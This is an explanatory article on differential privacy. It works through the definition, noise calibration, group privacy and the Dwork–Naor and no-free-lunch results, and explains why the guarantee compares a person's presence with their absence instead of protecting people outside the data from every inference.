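# Differential privacy and the people who are not in the dataset

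## Differential privacy, and who counts as outside the data

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation publishes from a confidential dataset. Organisations that have adopted it include the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple. A differentially private release affects a person in almost the same way whether or not their record went into it, and the effect can be bad in both cases. Introductions to the idea often say that such a release cannot compromise people who are not in the data, which is false if taken literally and true only as a comparison between those two cases.

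Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates this with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up whether or not she took part, because the insurer needs only the finding and the knowledge that she smokes. She may also benefit from the study if it persuades her to quit. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, take the view that nobody leaked the smoker's information in such a case, since the harm came from the study's conclusions rather than the smoker's presence in it. No useful release can protect people from every inference of this kind, so Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proposed a relative promise instead of an absolute one.

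### The setting

A curator, such as a hospital or a statistics office, holds a dataset of people's records. A member is someone whose record is in the dataset, and everyone else is a non-member. The curator runs a randomised procedure, called a mechanism, on the dataset and publishes only its output, called the release. An observer reads the release and combines it with auxiliary information, which is whatever the observer knows from elsewhere, such as newspapers, voter rolls or a neighbour's habits.

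The observer may be an honest researcher or a snoop, and the curator cannot treat the two differently. In cryptography, the intended recipient of a message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. In differential privacy, as Dwork pointed out in the 2006 paper, the recipient and the eavesdropper are the same party reading the same numbers.

Published totals can reveal facts about individuals even when the individual records are kept private. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives an example involving two professors who use the same university database. In March, one reports that 202 of the 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, the other reports 201 out of 3,004. A student who reads both articles and finds out that a classmate named John dropped out in between can work out that John's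 family earns more than $350,000. If a mechanism had added random noise to both totals, so that the professors saw 204 and then 199, the difference would not have revealed his family's income.

For a mechanism to be useful, its noise must still let each record affect the output a little. In the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines considers the strictest possible rule, under which changing one record has no effect on the output. Anyone can turn any dataset into any other by adding and removing records one at a time. If no single step changes the output, the output is the same for every dataset, and nobody learns anything from it.

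### The definition

The number ε (epsilon), the privacy loss, sets how much "a little" is. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices; the formula makes no assumption about how the data arose or what the observer knows. D and D′ are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. When one record changes, no output can become more than about 1.105 times as likely at ε = 0.1, or about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in March 2025, describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting and note that many deployments have used values up to 20. At ε = 20 the factor is about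 485 million, so the formula alone offers very little protection, though the particular circumstances may add some.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which can mean two things. In the add-or-remove version, which Dwork spelled out in 2011, one dataset is the other with one record added or removed. Vadhan's *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) uses the change-a-record version, where both datasets have the same number of records, which the observer may know, and one record has different contents. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with privacy loss ε in the add-or-remove sense has at most 2ε in the change-a-record sense. The add-or-remove version fits questions about outsiders more directly, because it compares a dataset with the same dataset after one more person has joined.

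Differential privacy limits the ratio of probabilities because a limit on their difference, though simpler, can allow serious exposure. Vadhan gives the example of a mechanism that half the time publishes nothing and half the time publishes one member's full record, chosen at random. With 10,000 members, changing one record shifts the probability of any outcome by at most one in 20,000, yet half of all releases expose somebody completely. A limit on the ratio rules this mechanism out, because a record has no chance of appearing when its owner is out of the data and some chance when the owner is in, and zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero. A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side of the formula. One can read δ as a ceiling on the probability that the protection fails catastrophically.

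### One count, with and without one person

Nissim and colleagues give the example of a sample of 10,000 people, 38 of whom are HIV-positive. If the curator published the exact total, an observer who knew the status of every member but one could work out that member's status. The curator therefore adds noise to the total before publishing it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that founded the field, describes this method.

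The usual choice is Laplace noise. Its density at a value z is (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. The curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, which shifts the curve sideways by at most 1. That shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so a scale of b = 1/ε gives exactly the e^ε limit in the definition. The scale grows in proportion to how much one record can change the statistic, so if one record can change a total by 5, the noise has to be five times as wide.

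At ε = 0.1, the scale of the noise is 10. The true count is 38 if one particular HIV-positive person is in the sample and 37 if not.

| Published figure | Probability with the person (true count 38) | Probability without (true count 37) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 40.9% | 37.0% | 1.105 |
| Between 37 and 38 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.000 |
| 35 or less | 37.0% | 40.9% | 0.905 |

An observer who sees a figure of 40 or more has very slight evidence that the person is in the sample. Desfontaines explains the general point using betting odds, which one release can multiply or divide by at most e^ε. An observer who began with a 50% belief that the person was in the sample could end up anywhere from 47.5% to 52.5%.

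The noise makes the released count less accurate. It exceeds 10 in either direction in 37% of releases, and exceeds 30 in 5% of them. Nissim and colleagues compare this with the ordinary sampling error in a count of 38, which is about 6. In a small sample, the noise is the larger source of error. As the sample grows, the sampling error in the count grows too, but the noise stays the same size. With a million people and the same rate of infection, the count would be about 3,800 and the sampling error about 62, while the noise would still be around 10. The released count would then give the population's infection rate almost as precisely as a count without noise. So in a large sample, noise that hides each member does almost nothing to hide the rate, which also applies to people outside the sample.

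### Three properties of the guarantee

Post-processing a release means computing something from it without going back to the confidential data, such as by rounding it, feeding it to another program or matching it against a voter roll. None of this changes the privacy loss ε, because the outputs that would lead an observer to a given conclusion form a set S, and the definition already covers every set S.

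**Composition.** If a curator publishes one result with loss ε₁ and another from the same data with loss ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. In an example from Near and Darais, ten analyses at 0.1 each come to a total of 1. Loss has to accumulate in some way, because if a curator published the HIV count ten times, with fresh noise each time, readers could average the ten figures and cut the typical error to less than a third. For long series of releases, there are tighter bounds than the simple sum.

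**Group privacy.** When k records change together, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). One gets from the dataset with all k records to the dataset with none of them in k steps, and each step multiplies the probabilities by at most e^ε. The limit is mild for one record and collapses quickly:

| Records that change together (k), at ε = 0.1 | Factor e^(kε) | An outcome with a 1% chance without them could rise to | An observer at 50% could move to |
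|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 22,026 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

For a count with Laplace noise, these factors are upper bounds that can actually be reached. If 100 people who all have the condition join the sample together, the count rises by 100, and noise of scale 10 is too small to hide that. Nissim and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the guarantee is meaningful for groups of up to about 1/ε people and almost meaningless for groups of 10/ε or more. This limit is deliberate, because a mechanism that hid the joint effect of any large group would also hide the facts about populations that statisticians collect data to discover.

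### Three ways of being outside the data

A non-member is someone who has no record of their own in the dataset. Non-members still differ widely in how closely, and in what way, they are connected to it.

Some people outside a dataset are connected to it only through learned patterns, which are regularities that hold for members and non-members alike. None of the data came from them or from anyone close to them. Nissim and colleagues describe a schoolteacher with five years' experience who is about to start work in a new district. A friend reads a news article on teachers' salaries there, finds the average for someone with five years' experience, and learns roughly what he will earn. His own salary was not used to calculate those figures. Adding Laplace noise would not have protected him unless there was so much of it that the average became useless.

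Other non-members have relatives or friends in the data. For example, a woman who has never given a DNA sample may have ten relatives in a genetic study. Because the family shares genes, the relatives' records contain information about her, which makes them correlated records. Each relative has the protection of ε, but the woman's exposure depends on all ten records at once, so the appropriate limit comes from group privacy. At ε = 0.1, any output of the study is at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would have been if none of the ten had taken part. Without them, the study would expose her only to what it found out about people in general, so the factor of 2.7 limits what her relatives' participation can add. The actual addition may be much smaller, depending on how closely their records track her genes and on what the study publishes.

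Other people have no record in the dataset but are described in someone else's, as John's parents were. The university's database was about students, yet it was his parents' income that leaked. A differentially private mechanism would have given them some protection through their son. If he were their only child at the university, removing his record would also remove their income, so the limit would be e^ε, as it is for John. With two children enrolled, it would be e^(2ε).

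The guarantee weakens when many people write about the same person, as they do in email. Suppose 30 colleagues' mailboxes all mention one man's illness, and the man has no mailbox in the dataset. If the curator treats each mailbox as one record, then at ε = 0.1 the information about him can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^3, or about 20. If the curator treats each message as one record, and every colleague wrote ten messages about him, 300 records change together and the limit rises to e^30, which is effectively no protection. The two limits differ, even though ε is the same, because the curator chose a different unit of protection, meaning what counts as one record.

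## Why no useful release can keep outsiders safe from every inference

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius wrote the definition behind the absolute promise. Under his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. The person need not be in the data, because the definition covers everyone in a total population, such as all Swedish citizens, and not only the part a survey can reach, such as citizens living in Sweden. A survey of residents could therefore cause a disclosure about a Swede living abroad.

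Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, restated this as the goal that access to a database should not enable anyone to learn something about an individual that they could not learn without access. This wording is a paraphrase, although *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) prints it as Dalenius's own. Dalenius doubted that anyone could fully meet such a goal. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, quote his view that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible". Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, quote his remark that eliminating it may be possible "only by elimination of statistics".

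American officials reached the same view within a year. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted the definition and warned that demanding zero risk would end a large proportion of all releases. The definition is so broad that even a rough guess can count as disclosure. In one of the report's tables, 28 of the 30 benefit recipients in a county are black, so a reader can estimate a 0.93 probability that any particular recipient is black.

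### The height of Terry Gross

Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can keep outsiders safe from every inference. They introduce the proof with a story about Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a statistics office publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An observer has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but knows little else about her height. Once the averages are published, the observer can subtract two inches from the Lithuanian figure to calculate her exact height.

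The subtraction works whether or not Terry Gross is in the data, and differential privacy does not prevent it. Suppose the office measured 100,000 Lithuanian women, counting any height below 50 inches as 50 and any height above 80 inches as 80. Changing one woman's record would then move the average by at most 0.0003 inches. At ε = 0.1, a differentially private mechanism would add Laplace noise with a scale of 0.003 inches, which is enough to hide any one woman's contribution. The observer would still get Terry Gross's height to within a hundredth of an inch in 96% of releases.

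Only a useless release would keep her height safe. If the office published nothing, or only random numbers, the observer would never learn the Lithuanian average and could not subtract from it to work out her height.

### How the proof works

Dwork and Naor proved that, under some conditions on the data, auxiliary information of this kind exists for every useful mechanism. Their proof compares two observers who hold the same auxiliary information, only one of whom sees the release. That observer almost always learns a secret that the other almost never learns.

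A mechanism counts as useful here if its readers learn answers they could not have predicted. Dwork and Naor write these answers as a string of bits, w, called the utility vector, in which each bit answers a yes/no question about the data. The secret, or privacy breach, is another string, y, of ℓ bits. The proof allows any definition of a breach, as long as a breach is hard to produce without information about the database and someone who has the database can find one.

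Someone who knows the data then prepares the auxiliary information in four steps:

1. Find a secret y.
2. Work out w, the answers that readers will learn from the release.
3. Pick a random seed s, and use it to boil w down to a string r of the same length as the secret. The string r is the pad.
4. Combine the secret with the pad by XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The auxiliary information consists of s and y XOR r.

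An observer who sees the release knows w, so they can recompute r from the seed and apply XOR again to recover the original string. To an observer without the release, r is effectively random, so any string XORed with it also looks random. Cryptographers call this technique a one-time pad.

For example, suppose a man outside the dataset has one of 16 possible diagnoses, coded in four bits as 1011. A health survey of his city will answer eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than a fifth of adults smoke. The answers turn out to be w = 01100011. The seed pairs question 1 with question 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, and the XOR of each pair of answers gives one bit of the pad.

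| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| Secret diagnosis, y | 1011 |
| Pad made from the survey's answers, r | 0101 |
| Auxiliary information, y XOR r | 1110 |

An observer who holds 1110 and the seed, and reads the survey, can recompute the pad, 0101, and recover the diagnosis, 1011. Before the survey comes out, 1110 is useless. If the pad were 0000, the diagnosis would be 1110; if it were 1111, the diagnosis would be 0001; and each of the 16 possible pads gives a different diagnosis. As long as the eight answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, every diagnosis remains as likely as it was before. Because the man gave no data to the survey, whoever prepared the auxiliary information had to learn his diagnosis from somewhere else, just as somebody had to know how Terry Gross compared with Lithuanian women.

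Step 3 is needed because answers to real questions are rarely as even as coin tosses. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being yes, independently of the others. If the first four answers were the pad, someone could guess it 13% of the time. Pairing the answers lowers this to 7.3%, close to the 6.25% for a perfectly random pad. A procedure that turns a long, uneven string into a shorter, nearly even one is called a randomness extractor. Its error is the most that the remaining unevenness changes the probability of any event, about 0.03 here. Better extractors have far smaller errors.

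### The size of the gap

In the survey example, the diagnosis was unrelated to the answers. Dwork and Naor also had to handle secrets that are related to the answers, because anyone who knew such a secret could partly predict w, making the pad less random. They therefore require that, at the outset, nobody can guess w with a probability better than 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), where Υ (upsilon) is a margin that the extractor uses up. This means w has a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ bits.

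The figure 3ℓ comes from an argument by contradiction. A secret is "revealing" if someone who knows it could guess w with probability above 2^−(ℓ+Υ). Suppose the database's secret is revealing with probability above 2^−ℓ. Then someone who knows nothing could pick a secret at random, which is right with probability 2^−ℓ, and guess the most likely w for that secret. Multiplying the three probabilities shows that this guess would be right with probability above 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), which the requirement rules out. So the database's secret is revealing with probability at most 2^−ℓ.

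The observer with the release succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and the observer without it succeeds with a probability of at most μ + ε + 2^−ℓ. The gap between them is at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ).

The ε in this formula is the extractor's error, not the privacy loss ε of differential privacy, although Dwork and Naor use the same letter for both in different parts of their paper. The right-hand column below gives illustrative values for a 20-bit secret, which is enough to identify one of about a million possibilities.

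| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Chance that the database holds no secret of the required length | 1% |
| μ | Highest chance of obtaining a secret from the release alone, with no auxiliary information | 1% |
| ε | Extractor error: how far the pad is from perfectly random | about one in a million |
| 2^−ℓ | Limit on the chance that the secret is a revealing one | about one in a million |

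With these values the gap is at least 98 percentage points. Dwork's earlier proof has no 2^−ℓ term because Dwork assumed that no secret would make w too predictable.

A large release can easily meet the conditions. A margin of Υ = 2 log₂(1/ε) is sufficient, which is 40 bits for an error of one in a million, so a 20-bit secret needs 100 bits of unpredictability in w. A hundred answers as uncertain as independent coin tosses would supply that. The 2010 US census produced about 150 billion statistics (Abowd and Hawes, 2022, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*). Many of those overlap or are zeros, but the release still far exceeds the requirement. The attack also needs little computation. Once the secret is known, preparing the auxiliary information takes little more work than running the mechanism and reading its output.

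The auxiliary information is in effect an encrypted copy of the secret, and the release is the key. Someone who knows the data also knows what readers will learn from the release, and can use that as a key to encrypt the secret in advance. Encrypted messages do not have this weakness. Dwork explains that someone who knows which message a sender will encrypt still cannot predict the ciphertext an eavesdropper will intercept, and so cannot use it as a key.

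### When the release is noisy

A differentially private mechanism adds noise, so readers see only an approximate version of w. In the survey example, suppose noise turns the sixth answer from no to yes. The observer then computes the pad as 0001 instead of 0101 and gets the wrong diagnosis, 1111. Whoever prepares the auxiliary information cannot correct for this, because the noise is random.

Dwork and Naor solve the problem with a fuzzy extractor, which cryptographers designed to make keys from fingerprints and other measurements that vary slightly each time. It takes a string and produces a pad r and a helper string p. Anyone who has p and a string close enough to the original can reconstruct r exactly.

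An error-correcting code can be used to build a fuzzy extractor, and the simplest such code repeats every bit three times. Suppose the two random bits are 01, which the code turns into 000111. If the approximate answers are 101100, the helper string is the XOR of 000111 and 101100, which is 101011. An observer whose release shows 101000, with one answer different, XORs it with the helper string and gets 000011. A majority vote within each group of three recovers 01, and the observer makes the pad from those bits.

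The helper string depends on the data, so it might reveal the secret by itself, which would undermine the proof. To avoid this, whoever prepares the auxiliary information runs the mechanism privately and makes p from its noisy output rather than from the true answers. The curator could have released that output, and by assumption nobody can get a secret from a release alone with a probability above μ, so the same is true of p. The helper string uses up some of the unpredictability in the answers, so the noisy case requires more of it, 3ℓ bits plus the length of p, but the gap is the same as before.

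Adding noise therefore cannot protect outsiders from every inference as long as the release remains close to the truth on most questions. Tschantz and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to differential privacy.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, give a simpler argument that needs no extractors and works even when the release is a single number. They measure usefulness by whether readers can tell datasets apart. Their measure pairs each of k datasets with its own set of possible outputs, and the sets do not overlap. If every dataset leads to an output in its own set with probability at least c, readers can tell the k datasets apart with that reliability. The mechanism's discriminant is the largest c that any choice of datasets and sets allows.

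The proof starts with k datasets that readers of the release can tell apart with reliability c, each paired with a different value of a secret. Suppose an observer considers these k pairs equally likely and everything else impossible. Before the release, the observer can guess the secret correctly with probability only 1/k. Afterward, the observer uses the output to pick a dataset, names the secret value paired with it, and is right with probability at least c. In the published theorem, the secret is the answer to a question about the dataset itself, so the k datasets must give k different answers. A secret about someone outside the data can be paired with the datasets in any way, because the link exists only in the observer's beliefs.

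Even a noisy count can reveal something about a person outside the dataset. Suppose there are ten possible datasets, with true counts of 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and the published count includes Laplace noise of scale 10, as for a count at ε = 0.1. An observer believes, for whatever reason, that the true count will be 100 times the final digit of a stranger's bank PIN. Rounding the published count to the nearest hundred recovers the true count at least 99.3% of the time. If the observer's belief is correct, their chance of naming the digit therefore rises from 10% to at least 99.3%.

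Dwork and Naor take a population as given and construct auxiliary information to fit it, while Kifer and Machanavajjhala place the link that enables the harmful inference in the observer's prior beliefs. In both cases, the observer already has part of the information needed for the inference, and the release supplies the rest.

A curator could prevent all of this by hiding much more than one record. Kifer and Machanavajjhala define free-lunch privacy by taking the formula for differential privacy and applying it to every pair of datasets instead of only to neighbouring ones. The probability of any output may then differ by at most a factor of e^ε, however different the data. This would protect outsiders, because no observer's probability for any fact about anyone could rise or fall by more than that factor. (Here ε is the privacy loss again.)

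The price is that readers can hardly tell any datasets apart. Suppose they could tell k datasets apart with reliability c. Run the mechanism on one of them. Its output falls in its own set with a probability of at least c, and in each of the other k − 1 sets with a probability of at least c/e^ε, since changing the dataset can reduce a probability only by the factor e^ε. The sets do not overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

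c + (k − 1) × c/e^ε ≤ 1, and therefore c ≤ e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε).

For ten datasets and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.105/10.105, or 10.9%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Under ordinary differential privacy at the same ε, the noisy count told ten datasets apart with 99.3% reliability. Collecting more data would not raise the limit, because the formula does not include the number of records. Under free-lunch privacy, a census of 300 million people would be no better than a smaller dataset at distinguishing a city where nobody is ill from one where everybody is.

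### What this means for ordinary releases

Dwork and Naor fairly describe their own adversary as "arguably contrived". The auxiliary information has to come from someone who knows both the secret and what the release will contain, and anyone who wanted to pass on the secret could simply state it. The theorem is not evidence that any actual release has exposed an outsider, and it does not estimate how often that happens or how much a typical reader learns.

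Abowd and Hawes point out that no limit on what an observer can learn from a release can hold for all auxiliary information, although limits may hold for specific kinds. In the extreme case, the observer already has the entire dataset. The mechanism uses only the dataset and its own random choices, so this observer can learn nothing new from the release about anyone outside the dataset.

Yet auxiliary information can be harmful even when nobody designed it to get around a privacy mechanism. People often know facts about one another in relative terms. Suppose an employment contract sets a woman's salary at 110% of the regional average for her occupation. A colleague who has read the contract but does not know the average learns her salary when the statistics office publishes that average, even if the woman took no part in the office's survey.

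Sometimes the observer needs even less auxiliary information. The insurer who raises a smoker's premiums needs only the fact that the person smokes. Abowd and Hawes note that an early study linking cigarettes to death from lung cancer enrolled its men in 1952, so its finding applies even to smokers who were not yet born. The researchers would have had to suppress the finding to leave an insurer's beliefs about those smokers unchanged.

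The theorem means that a curator cannot certify a useful release as safe for everyone no matter what observers already know. Many statisticians conclude that Dalenius's definition was too broad, and that curators should be held responsible for less. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of measuring risk against a list of requirements. No method met them all, but the with-or-without comparison behind differential privacy met the most. One requirement was that conclusions which generalise beyond the data should not count as breaches of confidentiality, so the inference about the smoker was ruled out as a breach from the start. Most of the paper's authors also worked at the US Census Bureau, which had already adopted differential privacy. They accept that conclusions which generalise can do harm, and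 argue only that the system protecting the data is not to blame.

The 2025 paper *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* similarly leaves each agency to decide how certain an inference must be before it counts as a disclosure.

 

A narrower definition clarifies what an agency is responsible for, but does not help the person whose secret someone has inferred. Tschantz and colleagues consider a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If it were trained with differential privacy, no single participant would make much difference to how well it worked. Anyone with the model and a photograph could still draw inferences about the person pictured, whether or not that person took part, and someone with the right background knowledge might use the model for another purpose, such as predicting health risks. A person invited to join such a study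 cannot rule out these other uses, because they depend on what other people know. Declining would barely reduce the risk, so someone worried about it would have to persuade the other participants to stay out as well.

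## What the guarantee says: your own record makes little difference

Differential privacy replaces the absolute promise with a comparison between a release that uses a person's record and one that leaves it out. A harmful disclosure can still occur, but Dwork and Naor say that the person's own record will not cause it and that the person could not have prevented it by acting differently.

Dwork and Naor imagine an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. Suppose her chance of refusal would be 10% without her record in the database. At ε = 0.1, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 11.1% or lower it to no lower than 9.0%. The limit covers the insurer's decision because a decision based on a release is a form of post-processing. The 10% may be far higher than her chance of refusal before the database existed, and the guarantee doesn't limit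 that increase. Since her record has so little effect, she has little to gain from hiding or falsifying it.

### An observer in two worlds

We can make the same comparison between an observer's beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, made an informal idea of Dwork and McSherry's precise in this way. Their observer starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to every dataset the curator might hold. In the actual world, the curator runs the mechanism on the real dataset. In the other world, the curator first replaces person i's record with a fixed default, such as a blank. The observer knows which world it is and how the mechanism works, reads the output, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior belief. Person i's privacy is safe, in this sense, if the posteriors in the two worlds are close for every output.

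If a person's record is left out of the data, anything an observer learns about that person must come from other people's records. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a census respondent called Jessie. An observer might still learn something about her from the make-up of her neighbourhood.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith apply the comparison to Alice, a smoker. Like Dwork's Mary, she pays higher premiums after a study of smoking, whether or not she took part.

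As an example with invented figures, suppose the insurer thinks it equally likely that 5% or 15% of smokers develop lung disease, which puts Alice's risk at 10%. A study of 1,000 smokers then reports 152 cases, after adding Laplace noise of scale 10. That count is about 10,000 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The insurer now puts Alice's risk at 15.0% if she stayed out of the study, or 15.1% if it knows she took part. The study has raised the estimate by five percentage points, and her own record accounts for a tenth of a point.

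### Why the two beliefs stay close

Write b(D) for the observer's prior probability that the dataset is D, and D₋ᵢ for the same dataset with person i's record replaced by the default. After an output t, the observer's posterior is b₀ in the actual world and bᵢ in the world without the record:

b₀(D | t) = Pr[M(D) = t] × b(D) ÷ Σ Pr[M(D′) = t] × b(D′)

bᵢ(D | t) = Pr[M(D₋ᵢ) = t] × b(D) ÷ Σ Pr[M(D′₋ᵢ) = t] × b(D′)

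Each sum runs over all the datasets D′ that the observer considers possible. D and D₋ᵢ are neighbouring datasets, so the expressions before the division signs differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The same is true of every term in the sums, and therefore of the sums themselves. Dividing one by the other can combine the two factors, which gives

e^(−2ε) ≤ b₀(D | t) ÷ bᵢ(D | t) ≤ e^(2ε).

The argument uses no property of b, so the bound holds for any prior belief, including one that links different people's records. It also holds for facts that are not in the dataset, such as whether someone will fall ill next year, because the output depends only on the dataset and the mechanism's random choices.

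Kasiviswanathan and Smith state a tighter bound in their theorem than their proof supports. In the theorem, the two posterior probabilities of any statement differ by at most e^ε − 1 for a mechanism with privacy loss ε. But the proof later in the paper assumes a mechanism with loss ε/2. For a mechanism with loss ε, the proof supports the factor of e^(2ε) above and a difference of at most e^(2ε) − 1. At ε = 0.1, that is 22 percentage points, compared with 10.5 in the theorem.

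The theorem's figure is still correct, because working with odds gives a tighter limit. Adding up the terms for the datasets in which a statement is true, and separately for those in which it is false, shows that the odds on the statement differ between the two worlds by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The two probabilities therefore differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

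| Observer's belief without the person's record | Highest possible belief with it, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.04% | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 98.5% |

The factor is e^(2ε) here, although an observer who only wants to know whether someone is in the data can change their odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a club publishes the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, with Laplace noise of scale 10. Adding or removing one voter changes this margin by 1, so ε is 0.1. An observer knows that everyone else's votes cancel out, and thinks one woman is equally likely to have voted yes or no. If the published margin is 12, the observer's belief that she voted yes rises to 55%. If she had not voted, it would have stayed at 50%. The extra ε arises because her yes vote raises the margin by 1 and her no vote lowers it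 by 1, so the two possible margins differ by 2, while each differs by only 1 from the margin without her.

The relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, gives a weaker assurance about beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the posteriors stay close with high probability if δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. This result assumes that the data are distributed as the observer believes, and it can fail if that belief is badly wrong.

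With Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, one person's record can greatly change what an observer concludes, as a counterexample credited to Dwork and McSherry shows. Suppose all 100,000 people in a dataset have a condition, but an observer is certain that 99,999 of them don't and puts the chance that the remaining man does at 50%. The curator publishes the total with Gaussian noise, at ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a billion. A figure near 100,000 is almost impossible under either of the totals the observer considered, 0 and 1, but it is billions of times more likely under 1. The observer therefore becomes virtually certain that the man has the condition. If his record had been left out, the observer would have stayed at 50%. Laplace noise would have prevented this, because it makes no figure more than e^ε times as likely under one total as under the other, however far the figure is from what the observer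 expected.

### Gertrude's premium

Wood and colleagues (2018), in the published version of the primer by Nissim and colleagues, express the comparison in dollars using the example of Gertrude, a 65-year-old with a $100,000 life insurance policy. Based on actuarial tables, her insurer estimates that she has a 1% chance of dying within the year and charges her $1,000. Researchers have invited her to join a medical study, but she worries that its tests will show a high risk of stroke and that her insurer will find out.

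Suppose first that she declines. The study finds that coffee drinkers are more likely to have strokes. Her insurer knows that she drinks coffee, raises its estimate of her risk to 2%, and charges her $2,000.

Now suppose she takes part, and her test results point to a 50% chance of dying from a stroke within the year. An insurer who saw those results might charge her more than $50,000. The researchers publish only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01.

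| Situation | Insurer's estimate of her risk | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 1% | $1,000 |
| After the study, if she stayed out | 2% | $2,000 |
| After the study, if she took part | at most 2.04% | at most $2,040 |
| If the insurer saw her test results | 50% | more than $50,000 |

The study raises her premium by $1,000 a year, even if she refuses to join. Taking part adds at most $40. It may add nothing or lower her premium slightly, since the bound limits decreases as well as increases.

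The 2018 primer put the upper limit at 2.02% and $2,020. A later version corrected this to the figures in the table, because the original had used a factor of e^ε where a limit on beliefs requires e^(2ε). The smaller figure is still correct if the insurer calculates premiums from the published summary by a fixed rule that ignores whether Gertrude took part. In that case her premium, averaged over all the noise the mechanism might add, rises by a factor of at most e^ε, or about $20. The $40 limit applies to any particular summary, even if the insurer knows she took part and allows for that.

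Gertrude has to decide before she knows what the study will find. The guarantee still helps her because it applies to every possible baseline. If the study would lead the insurer to a 3% estimate without her, her premium would be $3,000 if she stayed out and at most $3,060 if she joined. So she knows in advance that joining will add at most about 2% to her premium. This limit depends heavily on ε. At ε = 1, the most she could pay in the original case would be about $13,100 instead of $2,040.

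### Non-members as the benchmark

A non-member has no record to delete, so for them the definition compares the dataset with itself. Every mechanism passes that test, including one that publishes all the raw data. The limit on the effect of a person's own record therefore gives a non-member no protection. Differential privacy instead uses what happens to non-members as the standard for judging how members are treated.

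The standard can be low. The observer in the Lithuanian example learns Terry Gross's height whether or not her record is in the dataset. Differential privacy guarantees that a member in her position is exposed almost exactly as much as a non-member would be.

Kifer and colleagues call the world without a person's record that person's "privacy-preserving counterfactual world". On their account, an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's own data caused it. An old study of smoking therefore cannot breach the privacy of a smoker born after it ended, even if its finding raises their premiums. "Privacy-preserving" here means that nobody used the smoker's record, and an insurer may still be able to infer a lot about the smoker. Whether to call that inference a loss of privacy is a separate dispute.

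A member gains very little by opting out, for the same reason that a non-member would lose very little by joining. Gertrude would save at most $40 of a $1,040 increase. Wood and colleagues add that explicitly refusing can itself harm a person by drawing attention to them.

To avoid the $1,000 increase, Gertrude would need other people to stay out too. Removing k records can change the odds by a factor of at most e^(2kε). Lowering the insurer's estimate from 2% to 1% means roughly halving the odds, so at ε = 0.01 at least 36 participants would have to withdraw. The actual number might be far larger, since a study of thousands would probably find the link between coffee and strokes without any particular 36 of them.

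### Readings that compare before and after

A differentially private release can change what someone believes about you by more than a factor of e^ε. In the smoking study, the insurer's estimate for Alice rose from 10% to 15%, a factor of 1.5, while e^ε was 1.105. Many explanations of differential privacy compare an observer's belief before and after the release, and they typically give e^ε, incorrectly, as the largest factor by which it can change.

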